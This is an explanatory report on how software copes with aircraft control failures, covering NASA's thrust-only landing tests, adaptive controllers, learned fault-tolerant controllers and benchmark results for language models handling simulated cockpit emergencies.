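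Flight 232 was sinking at 27 feet per second in its last 20 seconds. The F-15's landing gear could withstand 10 feet per second, which left so little margin that NASA made no more landings in it using the propulsion-controlled aircraft (PCA) system.

Pilots steering the MD-11 with the knobs still had trouble in rough air because the aircraft turned sluggishly, and they needed three or four approaches to learn how far ahead to act. To fix this, the engineers connected the software to the radio beam that guides airliners to a runway. All 16 visiting pilots then flew a good approach on their first attempt, though only in smooth air and down to an imaginary runway 100 feet above the ground. In a separate study, all 100 simulated landings had safe sink rates and bank angles, in conditions up to severe turbulence.

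NASA also simulated a hydraulic failure for two pilots who had never seen the system working. They switched the system on by following a written notice and flew the approach down to 20 feet. The aircraft then floated along the runway because the engineers had tuned the landing software for a different flap setting, so the pilots went around.

For this failure, software flew far better than people did by hand. But Al Haynes found the method within moments of losing his controls, while the NASA engineers started with the method and had several years to refine it. Software can outperform a crew once someone has identified the failure and worked out which parts of the aircraft can substitute for the lost ones. The flights provide little evidence of whether software could work out both things itself.

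Even though the engineers knew which failure they were designing for, their models were wrong in places. At 170 knots, cutting the F-15's thrust first pushed the nose up, because less air flowed into the engine intakes on the sides of the fuselage. After a command to descend by two degrees, the flight path rose slightly and took about ten seconds to start falling. The simulator did not include this effect, which the engineers found by comparing flight data with old wind-tunnel results. They mostly avoided it by flying at 150 knots with the flaps down.

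The MD-11 also behaved unexpectedly when its crew turned off all three hydraulic systems. The simulator had predicted that the drifting control surfaces would make the aircraft settle at a speed about 20 knots higher, but it settled about 20 knots lower. The PCA software handled the difference, and the crew flew for 25 minutes without hydraulic pressure.

### Why airliners do not have it

Manufacturers never fitted the system to airliners, although the MD-11 had needed only software changes. The missile strike on the DHL cargo jet at Baghdad increased interest in it, according to Defense Daily's *System Enables Safe Landings With Total Failure of Normal Flight Controls*. Aviation Today's *Safety Throttles Only Aircraft Control* (2004) reported that supporters saw the threat of such attacks and the record of control failures as reasons to install it.

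The approval rules probably explain much of the manufacturers' reluctance. A manufacturer that has shown the loss of every hydraulic system to be extremely improbable gets no credit towards approval for designing for it. One of the visiting MD-11 pilots liked the idea but wrote that it needed more work "to move to the regulatory credit stage". Manufacturers also had a simpler remedy for the same damage, the valve that the FAA ordered after Sioux City.

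The software would also add a new hazard. The MD-11's flight computer could normally adjust engine power by only about 5 per cent, but the engine maker removed that limit for the tests because steering by thrust needs the full range. On a production aircraft, a fault in the connection between the computer and the engines could cause the wrong thrust during an ordinary flight, and the manufacturer would have to show that this was improbable enough.

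The number of lives at stake is also smaller than the death toll suggests. Aviation Today counted more than 1,000 deaths in crashes where crews had only the throttles, but 520 of them must have been on Japan Airlines 123, which had lost most of its fin. NASA tested PCA on an MD-11 with its fin in place. Control became much worse when the crew reduced one wing engine to idle and steered with the rudder.

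The system might still have helped aircraft that already have the valve, because the valve still leaves a crew without elevators to damp the phugoid. Burcham and colleagues tested that condition in flight with the computer controlling pitch through the engines, and the crew thought a safe landing would be easy.

### Adjusting the controls in flight

PCA has a fixed plan for one failure. *Adaptive control* is meant for a wider set of failures, in which the controls still work but have a stronger or weaker effect than normal. For instance, if ice or damage halves the effect of the ailerons, an adaptive controller should learn to move them twice as far.

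The controller compares the aircraft's measured motion with the motion predicted by a *reference model*, an equation for how the healthy aircraft should respond. The difference between the two is the *tracking error*. A rule called the *update law* uses this error to change the controller's *gains*, the numbers that set how far a control surface moves for a given command.

A version with a single gain is enough to show how this works. Let r be the roll rate the pilot commands, x the aircraft's actual roll rate and m the model's. The aileron movement is u, the gain is k, and b is the effect of the ailerons on the aircraft:

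- Aircraft: dx/dt = −x + b·u
- Controller: u = k·r
- Reference model: dm/dt = −m + r
- Tracking error: e = x − m
- Update law: dk/dt = −γ·e·r·sign(b)

Here γ is a positive number that sets how fast the controller adapts, and sign(b) is +1 or −1. If the ailerons work in the normal direction and the aircraft responds too weakly to a positive roll command, e is negative, so the gain rises. The ideal gain, k* = 1/b, makes the aircraft match the model exactly. Practical controllers adjust many gains this way, including some that multiply the measured motion.

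To prove that the scheme is stable, engineers define a quantity that combines the tracking error with the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + |b|·(k − k*)² ÷ 2γ

When we differentiate V using the equations above, the terms containing the gain error cancel, leaving dV/dt = −e². V therefore never grows, so both errors stay bounded, and for ordinary commands the tracking error approaches zero. The gain may stay wrong, however. If the pilot never commands a roll, for example, r is zero and the update law leaves the gain unchanged.

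The proof depends on several assumptions about the damaged aircraft:

- The engineers know the sign of b, meaning which way the aircraft rolls when the ailerons move.
- Some fixed gain would make the aircraft match the model, so b cannot be zero.
- The damage is constant, or changes slowly compared with the adaptation.
- The control surfaces can move as far and as fast as the controller commands.
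- The sensors are accurate, and the equation leaves out no important delay, gust or bending of the structure.

United 232 violated the second assumption. With b at zero, the controller would have kept raising its gain and commanding larger movements from surfaces that could not move. The update law can only rescale the connections its designers built, so the controller would never have used the throttles.

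### A control that works backwards

Breaking the first assumption is more dangerous, because the controller then makes the problem worse. Suppose b and k both start at 1, γ is 1, and the pilot holds a steady command of r = 1. In the table below, the ailerons either lose half their effect (b = 0.5) or begin to work backwards (b = −1). In both cases, the update law still treats b as positive.

| Seconds | Model's roll rate | Half effect: gain | Half effect: actual roll rate | Reversed: gain | Reversed: actual roll rate |
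|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.34 | 1.79 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.49 | 0.56 | 4.00 | −2.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 8.25 | −4.75 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.93 | 0.86 | 16.15 | −9.61 |

With weakened ailerons, the gain climbs towards its ideal value of 2 and the aircraft catches up with the model. With reversed ailerons, the aircraft rolls the wrong way, and the update law treats this as too weak a response and raises the gain. After four seconds, the aircraft is rolling the wrong way at nearly ten times the commanded rate. If the gain had simply stayed at 1, the wrong-way roll would have levelled off at about the commanded rate. (A controller that also feeds back the measured roll rate could diverge even with fixed gains.)

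Some update laws do not need the sign. The American mathematician Roger Nussbaum published an early one in 1983. Such a controller tries gains in one direction and then the other, with larger and larger swings, until one works. That is acceptable in a proof, but an airliner might hit the ground or break up during the search.

Mechanics produced the reversed case on a real airliner in 2018. During heavy maintenance at Alverca, near Lisbon, they installed the aileron cables of an Air Astana Embraer 190 the wrong way round. Nobody noticed the mistake during the later maintenance checks or the pilots' check before take-off. Flight 1388 left on 11 November with six people on board, and when the pilots tried to level the wings, the aircraft banked further. The cockpit displayed alerts about the extreme attitudes but no fault that would explain them.

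At one point the pilots asked for a heading towards the sea so they could ditch. They then switched the flight controls to direct mode, which removes much of the computer processing between the pilots' inputs and the control surfaces, and the aircraft became easier to control. They landed at Beja, in southern Portugal, on their third approach, about two hours after take-off. Everyone survived, but the flight strained the aircraft so badly that it never returned to service. The pilots apparently never worked out during the flight that the ailerons were reversed.

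Fortunately, the Embraer had no adaptive controller of the kind in the table. Such a controller's update law would have kept increasing the gain, whereas the pilots could at least use the wheel less.

Software could handle this fault easily if its designers had thought of it. It would move the ailerons slightly, measure which way the aircraft rolled and reverse its commands if necessary, within a second or two. Here again, most of the difficulty lies in identifying the failure. The pilots could have run the same test with a small turn of the wheel, but they would first have had to suspect a fault that pilots almost never encounter.

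### The X-15 and a later F-15

An adaptive control system contributed to a fatal X-15 accident as early as 1967. The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space, where the air is so thin that its control surfaces had almost no effect. The system, installed on one of the three X-15s, kept its gains as high as it could and lowered them when it detected a small, rapid oscillation, the usual sign that a gain is too high.

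On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams flew this aircraft to about 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance from an experiment on board had degraded the controls, and Adams, who was probably also misreading an instrument, let the nose drift far off course. The aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound and came out of it in a steep, upside-down dive. The adaptive system then began a large pitching oscillation, which prevented the system from lowering its gain as the air grew thicker. The control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and the oscillation grew until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

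The aircraft was out of the spin and still high enough to recover when the oscillation began, so the adaptive system may have removed the last chance of recovery, although it did not cause the spin. The accident also shows why the assumption about how fast the control surfaces can move matters. Once a surface is moving at its maximum speed, a higher gain cannot make it respond faster, and the extra delay can feed the oscillation.

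NASA returned to adaptive control in the 2000s, using a different F-15 from the one in the thrust tests. This controller had a reference model and a neural network whose weights changed in flight according to the tracking error. The network therefore learned during the emergency, whereas most learned controllers are trained beforehand. To simulate damage, the engineers had the computer freeze one of the tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With one side frozen, a command to raise the nose also rolls the aircraft.

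Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with the network on and then off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch. But in roll it introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections enlarge the aircraft's swings. The pilot and the network were both adapting, and the stability proof above covers only the network. The engineers had also chosen the failure themselves, and the pilot could restore the frozen surface by switching the experiment off.

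### Planning a landing for a crippled aircraft

Controllers that keep the wings level do not choose where to land, which is a slower decision. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) describes software for making that choice. Its example is a Cessna 182, a small single-engine aircraft, whose engine has failed near Washington, D.C.

The planner scores the available runways. Half of the weight goes to how much height the aircraft has to spare, and the rest to wind, runway size and whether a landing would disturb airline or military traffic. The planner then builds a path to the highest-scoring runway by trying turns and descents one after another, favouring those that keep the aircraft away from busy air routes and crowded areas. If it finds no path within a set number of steps, it uses a simpler route made of straight lines and fixed turns.

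Tekaslan and Atkins ran 1,000 simulated emergencies. When the planner accounted only for air traffic, the search failed in 18 cases and the simple method in seven, but at least one of the two always found a path. Where both succeeded, the search cut average exposure to traffic from 8.1 to 3.9 seconds, on a scale that counts time in the busiest airspace in full. The search averaged 2.9 seconds on a laptop. A pilot might take far longer to compare the same routes, especially while trying to restart an engine.

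Its speed depends on how much it receives in advance:

- **How the damaged aircraft glides.** Engineers calculated a table of safe descent angles beforehand for a Cessna with a dead engine and an otherwise intact airframe.
- **The wind**, which it treats as known and steady.
- **A list of landing sites**, in this case six airports.
- **Confirmation that the aircraft can reach at least one of them.** All 1,000 test cases met this condition.

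Unexpected damage would most easily make the first item wrong. Suppose the table lists a glide of nine feet forward for each foot of height lost, but a bent wing has reduced this to seven. From 5,000 feet, the planner would calculate a range of 7.4 nautical miles when the real range is 5.8. It would treat a runway 6.5 nautical miles away as reachable, and the aircraft would come down short of it. The planner could correct the table by measuring the real glide for a while, but the aircraft would lose height in the meantime.

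Tekaslan and Atkins cite US Airways 1549 as one reason for building such a planner. The hardest question on that flight was whether the aircraft could reach a runway, but their tests begin with a runway already known to be within reach. The planner could also choose only among airports, so it would have considered the Hudson only if a designer had added the river to its list of landing sites.

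## Learned controllers facing failures absent from training

NASA's engineers wrote their controllers' equations for a particular kind of damage. Designers can train a learned controller in a simulator on far more kinds of damage than they could write equations for. That ought to prepare it better, but the failures in most published tests are far from unprecedented.

### Training by trial and error

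Most learned flight controllers come from *reinforcement learning*. A neural network flies a simulated aircraft over and over, a formula scores each flight, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the score. One round works like this:

1. The simulator starts a flight, with or without a fault.
2. Many times a second, the network reads the *state* (measurements such as roll rate, pitch and height) and issues an *action* (commands to the control surfaces or engines). Some randomness in the commands makes the network try things it would otherwise never do.
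3. The simulator calculates how the aircraft moves and returns a *reward*, a number that is higher when the aircraft is closer to what the engineers want.
4. The algorithm changes the network's weights so that commands which led to more reward become more likely.

The algorithm tries to raise the total reward over the flight:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The trained network is called a *policy* because it maps each state to an action.

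In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) of Delft University of Technology trained a controller this way for a simulated Cessna Citation 500, a small business jet. The network for pitch, roll and sideslip issued commands 100 times a second and was trained on 500 flights of 20 seconds each, less than three hours in all. Training can now include much more flying. In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a drone controller the equivalent of 2.3 years of flying in 53 minutes by running thousands of simulated drones at once.

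Engineers normally freeze the network's weights before the controller flies. The network still responds to each new measurement, but by a fixed rule, whereas an adaptive controller keeps adjusting its gains in flight.

### Two ways to train for many faults

In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws a different fault for each training flight. Call the fault τ and the distribution that the engineers draw it from p(τ). The algorithm then looks for the policy π with the highest average score:

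J(π) = average of G(π, τ), with τ drawn from p(τ)

A fault that p leaves out adds nothing to J, so training does not reward the controller for handling it. Averaging also favours compromise between faults that the controller cannot tell apart. Suppose a jammed rudder pulls the nose left in half the training flights and right in the other half, the ideal correction is +1 in one case and −1 in the other, and the penalty is the square of the error. A controller that cannot tell the two cases apart minimises its average penalty by making no correction, which gives a penalty of 1. If it could tell them apart, it could reduce the penalty to zero.

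*Meta-learning* is meant to let it tell them apart. In MAVEN, a second network called an encoder reads records of recent flight. Each record contains what the drone measured, what the controller commanded, the reward, and what the drone measured next. The encoder condenses them into a description z, and the policy chooses its action from the current state and z together:

- Description: z drawn from q(z | recent records)
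- Action: a drawn from π(a | state, z)
- Objective: the same average of G over p(τ), with the policy now using z

Zhou and colleagues train the encoder, without labeling the faults, to produce six numbers, called z, that help predict the drone's next movement and reward. A drone with a weak rotor moves differently from a healthy one after the same command, so it gets a different z. In flight, z changes while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

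The first tests varied the drone's weight. On a short course with a 260-gram drone, a domain-randomised controller took 2.63 seconds, MAVEN took 1.56, and a specialist controller trained for that exact weight took 1.54.

### Three tests that share a name

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for tests of very different difficulty. A *failure family* is the set of faults that a controller's designers described with adjustable parameters, such as which surface is stuck and at what angle. For a controller trained on rudder jams of up to 20 degrees, the tests would be:

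| Test | Example | What carries over from training |
|---|---|---|
| In-range | Rudder jams at 13.7 degrees | Both the kind of problem and its approximate size |
| Beyond-range | Rudder jams at 28 degrees | The kind of problem, but the correction may need more movement than the other surfaces have |
| Outside-family | The tail fin tears off | Possibly nothing |

Some studies vary conditions other than the fault. Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, report that their controller generalised to unseen upsets after 6,000 simulated flights. Those upsets were new starting positions and motions, so the result is useful for spin recovery but provides little evidence about controlling a broken aircraft. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, argue more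 broadly that evaluations of learned controllers are often narrow or rest on inconsistent assumptions.

### Surfaces that jam in training and oscillate in the test

In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) simulated a small uncrewed aeroplane. In training, its left aileron, right aileron or rudder jammed at 0, 25 or 50% of its maximum deflection, in either direction. They left out larger jams because these might have made the planned path physically impossible to follow.

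They then ran two sets of 1,000 test flights. The first set added jams at 12.5% and 37.5%. This was an in-range test, and a fairly gentle one, because five of the nine possible settings had also been in the training. In the second set, the faulty surface kept jumping to new positions within 20 percentage points of a central value, staying at each for 0.2 to 1 second. The fault lasted up to ten seconds.

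All the controllers received six numbers describing the fault, which gave the position of each of the three surfaces and whether it had failed. A plain network took these as extra inputs. In the other two designs, a second network used them to adjust the main network, either by scaling and shifting its internal signals (FiLM) or by altering its weights (LoRA). The table shows the results for the rudder as distance from the planned path, in metres.

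| Network | Jammed: average peak error | Jammed: worst error | Oscillating: average peak error | Oscillating: worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.6 | 36.8 | 79.4 | 159.9 |
| FiLM | 9.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 26.7 |
| LoRA | 9.7 | 21.6 | 20.1 | 29.9 |

The plain network performed much better with oscillating ailerons, where its average peak errors were 11 and 15 metres. Ailerons had jammed twice as often as the rudder in training because there are two of them, and Marquis and Farhood suspect this explains the difference. If they are right, even a small imbalance in p(τ) can leave a weakness that shows up only under a new fault.

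The oscillation test falls between beyond-range and outside-family. The pattern over time was new, and a surface oscillating around 50% could reach 70%. If the simulator drew positions evenly, about 15% of them were beyond the training range. But the faults affected the same three surfaces, and the same six numbers still described them completely.

The simulator gave the networks the six numbers throughout, updating them as the surface moved, so none of the networks had to identify the fault. Position sensors could supply these numbers on a real aircraft, but the numbers cannot represent a missing fin or a dead engine. An estimator could instead infer faults from the aircraft's motion, as in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026), though that paper's mathematical guarantees cover only constant and slowly changing faults.

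The good results also depended on design choices that nobody could have settled in advance. The figures above are for the best controller of each type. The LoRA design has a setting that limits how much the second network can alter the first. The controller worked well with this set to 32 or 64, but at 48 its peak error with an oscillating rudder exceeded 150 metres.

### A drone with one weak rotor

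MAVEN's task was harder because it received no description of the fault. It was trained on losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of maximum thrust in any one of a drone's four rotors. Zhou and colleagues then tested it in simulation on 100 random courses at each of several levels of damage, and compared it with standard reinforcement learning, trained only on a healthy drone, and with domain randomisation over losses of 0 to 50%.

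| Thrust lost on one rotor | Standard training | Domain randomisation | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% of courses completed | Over 96% | Nearly all |
| 45% | 11% | Over 96% | Nearly all |
| 60% (beyond range) | 0% | 31% | Over 70% |

Domain randomisation was almost as reliable as MAVEN inside the range, but lost most of its advantage just outside that range. Working out the fault in flight clearly helped at 60%.

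The 60% test is easier than it sounds. The drone's maximum thrust is 3.5 times its weight, so to hover each rotor needs:

1 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 29% of its maximum thrust

A rotor that has lost 60% of its thrust can still support an ordinary hover. Past a loss of about 71%, it can no longer carry its quarter of the drone's weight, so the drone has to shift the load to other rotors and fly while spinning. Habib, Maqsood and Fayyaz ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated drone for the complete loss of a propeller. Before training began, they changed the goal to staying at the same height, with no requirement to stay in place or face a given way.

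Zhou and colleagues also flew a real drone, fitting one undersized propeller to cut that rotor's thrust at hover by about 30, 45 or 70%. The drone completed both courses at each level without retraining. Two flights at 70% are encouraging but can't establish a success rate, since a controller that failed half the time would still complete both one time in four. The weak propeller was also in place before take-off, so these flights did not test the moment of failure. A separate experiment came closer to testing that. The researchers stuck magnets to the drone while it hovered, raising its weight from 330 grams to 440 and then 550, which was beyond the training limit of 500. It flew nearly the same path each time. In all these flights, cameras in the laboratory supplied the drone's position and attitude, which a damaged aircraft outdoors would have to measure for itself.

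### What has flown on a business jet

Dally and van Kampen trained their Citation controller only on an undamaged aircraft, then tested it on six faults without changing its weights. It kept the aircraft stable and completed the test manoeuvre with each fault. When the ailerons lost 70% of their effect, the controller more than doubled their movement and followed the commanded turns almost as well as before. With the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, it still followed the commanded climb, but it had a constant roll error of about 15 degrees and kept sending commands to the jammed rudder.

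This result is striking for a controller that had met no faults in training, but most of the faults only weakened or offset a control that still worked in the normal direction. Even the "structural failure", a partial loss of the horizontal tail, only reduced the elevator's effect and the tail's damping of pitch by 70%. Moving the elevator further was still the right response, so the controller did not need a new method. The sixth fault, cargo sliding towards the tail, required an elevator position the controller had seldom used, and the aircraft had trouble descending.

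In Dally and van Kampen's study, only 7 of 27 training attempts produced a controller that flew the healthy aircraft well enough. Engineers can discard the bad controllers on the ground, but passing a test on a healthy aircraft does not show that a controller will handle damage. The study illustrates one response to each fault, so it does not give a success rate for damaged flight.

All of that happened in simulation. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a different kind of learning on the real aircraft, a Citation II. The controller started each trial with no model of the aircraft and learned while flying. For 20 to 25 seconds, the computer moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and measured the response. The controller then used what it had learned to follow commanded pitch or roll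 rates, one axis at a time. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) call the flights a world first for this category of aircraft in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*.

The team flew 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023 and marked five as unsuccessful. In two of the five, the controller had learned the wrong sign for a control's effect, the same error that makes an adaptive controller diverge. The last 11 trials all succeeded, including flights with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees. These settings change how the aircraft responds, but the pilots selected them beforehand and steadied the aircraft before switching the controller on. None of the trials tested an aircraft failure. A crew whose aircraft is rolling over may also not have 20 seconds for measurements.

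### United 232 as a test

A learned controller on United 232 would have had to learn to use engine thrust in place of the control surfaces. Whether it could have done so would depend on four choices its designers made before training.

| Design choice | What thrust steering requires |
|---|---|
| Actions | A separate command for each engine, over its full range of power |
| Sensors | Attitude, rotation, airspeed, height, position relative to the runway, and the actual speed of each engine |
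| Simulator | Slow engines, the effects of thrust on roll and pitch, the phugoid, ground effect, and practice in steering with little or no help from the control surfaces |
| Reward | Credit for heading, descent and a survivable touchdown, even when they come long after the command |

Most of the controllers above fail the first requirement, because no amount of training could teach them to steer with the engines. Dally and van Kampen's network commands only the elevator, ailerons and rudder, while a separate auto-throttle holds the speed. Marquis and Farhood's aeroplane has one propeller, so it cannot steer with uneven thrust.

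Wu and Litt (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Flight Control Allocation With Distributed Electric Propulsion*, come closer. They simulated a NASA design for an airliner with 16 electric fans along its wings, and their controller turned it by combining uneven thrust with ailerons and rudder. They trained another version to make up for the lost thrust when the leftmost fan stopped, but they tested it on that same failure. Their reward penalised large changes in thrust, which makes sense in normal flight. If the penalty were too strong, it could teach a controller to avoid the large thrust changes that United 232 needed.

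The sensors are less of an obstacle, since Burcham and colleagues landed the MD-11 controlled by engine thrust alone after changing only the software in its existing computers. Simulators can also represent this kind of flying, as Burcham reports successful thrust-only tests in simulations of the C-17, 757 and 747.

Delay is a bigger problem. On the DC-10, a thrust manoeuvre could take 20 to 40 seconds. Dally and van Kampen used γ = 0.99 at 100 steps a second, so a reward 20 seconds after a command counts for:

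0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002 of its full value

That setting suits elevators, which act almost at once. With thrust, the algorithm would count some benefit early, as the nose began to swing, but almost none of the later change in flight path. If a separate network chose thrust once a second, a reward 20 seconds away would be only 20 steps away and would count for 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its full value. MAVEN's encoder would need a similar change, because each of its buffers holds up to 256 records of a hundredth of a second, which would cover less than three seconds of continuous flight.

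Engineers could fix all of this. A controller trained on frozen control surfaces would then probably fly the damaged DC-10 better than a crew could, as NASA's programmed controller did with the MD-11. But its training would include the loss of all the control surfaces, so it would have discovered how to steer with thrust on the ground, months before the flight. This difference doesn't matter to passengers as long as someone thought to include the failure in training.

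A stricter test would leave that failure out of training. Engineers could give a controller separate throttles, train it on engine failures and on one or two frozen surfaces at a time, and then freeze every surface at once. The controller might pass, because if it had learned to add uneven thrust whenever the rudder jammed, it would already be moving the throttles in the right direction. No such test of a learned controller appears to have been published, so this is speculation.

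### Whether broader training would cover it

There is a good argument that designers don't need to foresee particular accidents, because any failure affects the aircraft's motion by changing the forces and turning effects acting on it. Nobody predicted that a burst fan disk would cut three hydraulic systems on a DC-10, but a simulator can reproduce the effect by freezing the control surfaces, without modeling the disk. A program that froze surfaces and stopped engines at random would eventually produce the same combination.

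Computing power makes this plausible. Suppose an aircraft has ten parts, each of which can be in one of five conditions. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and flying for one minute with each would take 18.6 years. At the speed of MAVEN's simulator, a computer could simulate all of that flying in about seven hours, though an accurate airliner simulation might run more slowly.

Drone racing offers some evidence that varied training helps. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained one controller on a constantly changing set of computer-generated tracks. It completed 69.8% of its test runs on tracks it had never seen, compared with 2.4% for an earlier method and none for controllers trained on a single track. It also completed all four unseen tracks it flew with a real drone. Its simulated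 laps were about 15% slower than those of controllers trained specifically for each track.

However, only the track changed, not how the drone responded to commands, which damage would alter. The researchers say human pilots can usually complete an unfamiliar track on the first attempt, so 69.8% may be below the human standard even for this easier problem.

Covering every combination also quickly becomes impossible. With 20 parts instead of ten, the seven hours become nearly 8,000 years. The designers then have to choose a sample of combinations, and the training objective can hide a bad result because it averages the scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one training flight in 10,000 has no working control surfaces. A controller that crashes on all of those flights loses at most 0.0001 from its average. Engineers can make the failure more common in training, but they first have to decide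 that it is important enough.

Green and colleagues automated part of this choice by replacing a track once the controller's reward on it levelled off, which raised their overall score by about 10%. The same rule could discard a fault on which the controller had made no progress, which might happen with thrust steering early in training because of its long delays. Practice with a fault also doesn't guarantee improvement. When Dally and van Kampen retrained their controller on each of the six faults, performance stayed the same or got worse in five cases.

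The simulator's equations also limit what a controller can learn, because random faults can vary only what the equations contain. NASA's F-15 simulator left out the effect of thrust on the air entering the engine intakes, so training on random faults in it would not have taught a controller to expect that effect. A controller that infers the aircraft's behaviour in flight, as MAVEN does, might correct for some errors of this kind. MAVEN's success on a real drone after training only in simulation is modest evidence for this.

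Broad training therefore seems a good way to prepare for unforeseen causes with foreseeable effects, as on United 232. It works much less well for damage that changes the aircraft in ways the simulator cannot represent. It also doesn't change the goal the designers chose, so a controller rewarded only for reaching a runway gets no reward for trying anything else.

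## Language models as problem solvers in an emergency

A controller that keeps a damaged aircraft level still cannot decide that the runway is no longer the right goal, or find a way to use the engines that the designers never planned. A language model might do both, because it can read the warnings, recall how the aircraft's systems work and write a plan for faster software to carry out.

In 2023 Sarter and colleagues doubted that AI could reason this way. They wrote that it lacked common sense, did not understand cause and effect, stopped learning when its training ended, and could not reason ethically. They took all four points from a June 2021 Forbes article by Rob Toews, which came out more than a year before ChatGPT and described systems that are now several generations old.

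### Four claims from 2021

*What AI Still Can't Do* (SwissCognitive, 2021), a reprint of Toews's article, illustrates common sense with a story about a man who goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip. People know that he ate the steak, though the story never says so. Current language models rarely get such inferences wrong.

Language models are much weaker at some tasks that depend on looking closely. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested vision with problems such as counting tangled loops. People solved 96.1% of the problems, while the best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. On Qantas 32, the second officer walked into the cabin to look at the damaged wing. Newer models may do better, but a score that low is a good reason not to let a model judge such damage from a picture.

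To illustrate causal reasoning, Sarter and colleagues suppose that red cars have more accidents than others. If this is because drivers misjudge how far away red objects are, it is safer to buy a car of another colour. If it is because reckless people prefer red, the colour makes no difference. A pilot needs similar reasoning to predict what an untried control movement will do.

*Physics literacy*, the ability to find and apply physical laws, is easiest to test with laws that a model cannot have memorised. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes models working in invented worlds, including one where force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops the moment nothing pushes it. Across 105 numerical predictions in two such worlds, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong. This is encouraging because getting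 the direction wrong makes an adaptive controller diverge when the ailerons work backwards.

The models were less reliable at working out the laws from observations. In a world where quantities decayed over time, they could describe the decay in each of four domains but did not infer that a single rate governed them all. Diagnosing an aircraft can require a similar inference, tracing a dozen warnings to one fault. The models also often failed to detect their own mistakes.

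Toews's claim about learning is still true in a narrow sense, since a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it. But the model can use everything in its *context*, the text and readings it has received so far, so information it received early on can inform later replies. MAVEN, the drone controller, also adapted to damage with fixed weights. During a single flight, acting on the latest reading matters much more than retaining it for the next day, and in simulated cockpits models have sometimes failed to act on new readings.

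The evidence on ethics is thinner. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave 36 pilots and one language model the same hypothetical choices. One was whether to return with 20 people already rescued or try to save 30 more, with a 50% chance of losing everyone. The gamble saves more people on average (0.5 × 50 = 25), and the model took it, but none of the pilots did. The model also chose the riskier option in three flying scenarios, such as continuing through a storm, where every pilot chose the safer one. The model was Phi-3-Mini, which is very small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It is more useful as a reminder that somebody has to tell a model how much risk to accept.

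### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

The most direct test of language models in aircraft emergencies comes from Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*. They built a simulated cockpit for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, and wrote 73 tasks based on the two handbooks. The tasks include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not come down. The captain is assumed to be flying, and the model works the switches and levers:

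1. The model receives an instruction from the captain and 12 software tools, which let it read instruments, move controls and look up information such as the weather.
2. It chooses what to read or move, sees the result and continues.
3. The simulator keeps track of facts the model cannot read directly, such as whether a fire is out, and changes them only when the model has done what the procedure requires.
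4. The run ends when the model declares that it has finished, or after 48 turns.

A run succeeds only if every required item ends up in the right state and the model breaks none of the task's safety rules. The 73 tasks have 259 of these rules in total, such as never cutting off the fuel to a working engine. The simulator does not warn the model when it breaks a rule, and the violation still counts if the model puts the control back afterwards.

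Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each task. They supplied no emergency procedures or checklists, so the models had to recall the steps. The table gives the four best results and the worst.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks on which all three runs succeeded | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
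| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

If all the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, a model that succeeds 72.6% of the time would be expected to succeed in all three runs on about 38% of the tasks (0.726³). GPT-5.6-sol did so on 39 of the 73 tasks, or 53%, so its failures were partly concentrated in particular tasks. On the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs. Engineers could let the model handle only the emergencies in which it had proved reliable, but that would not help with an emergency it had never faced.

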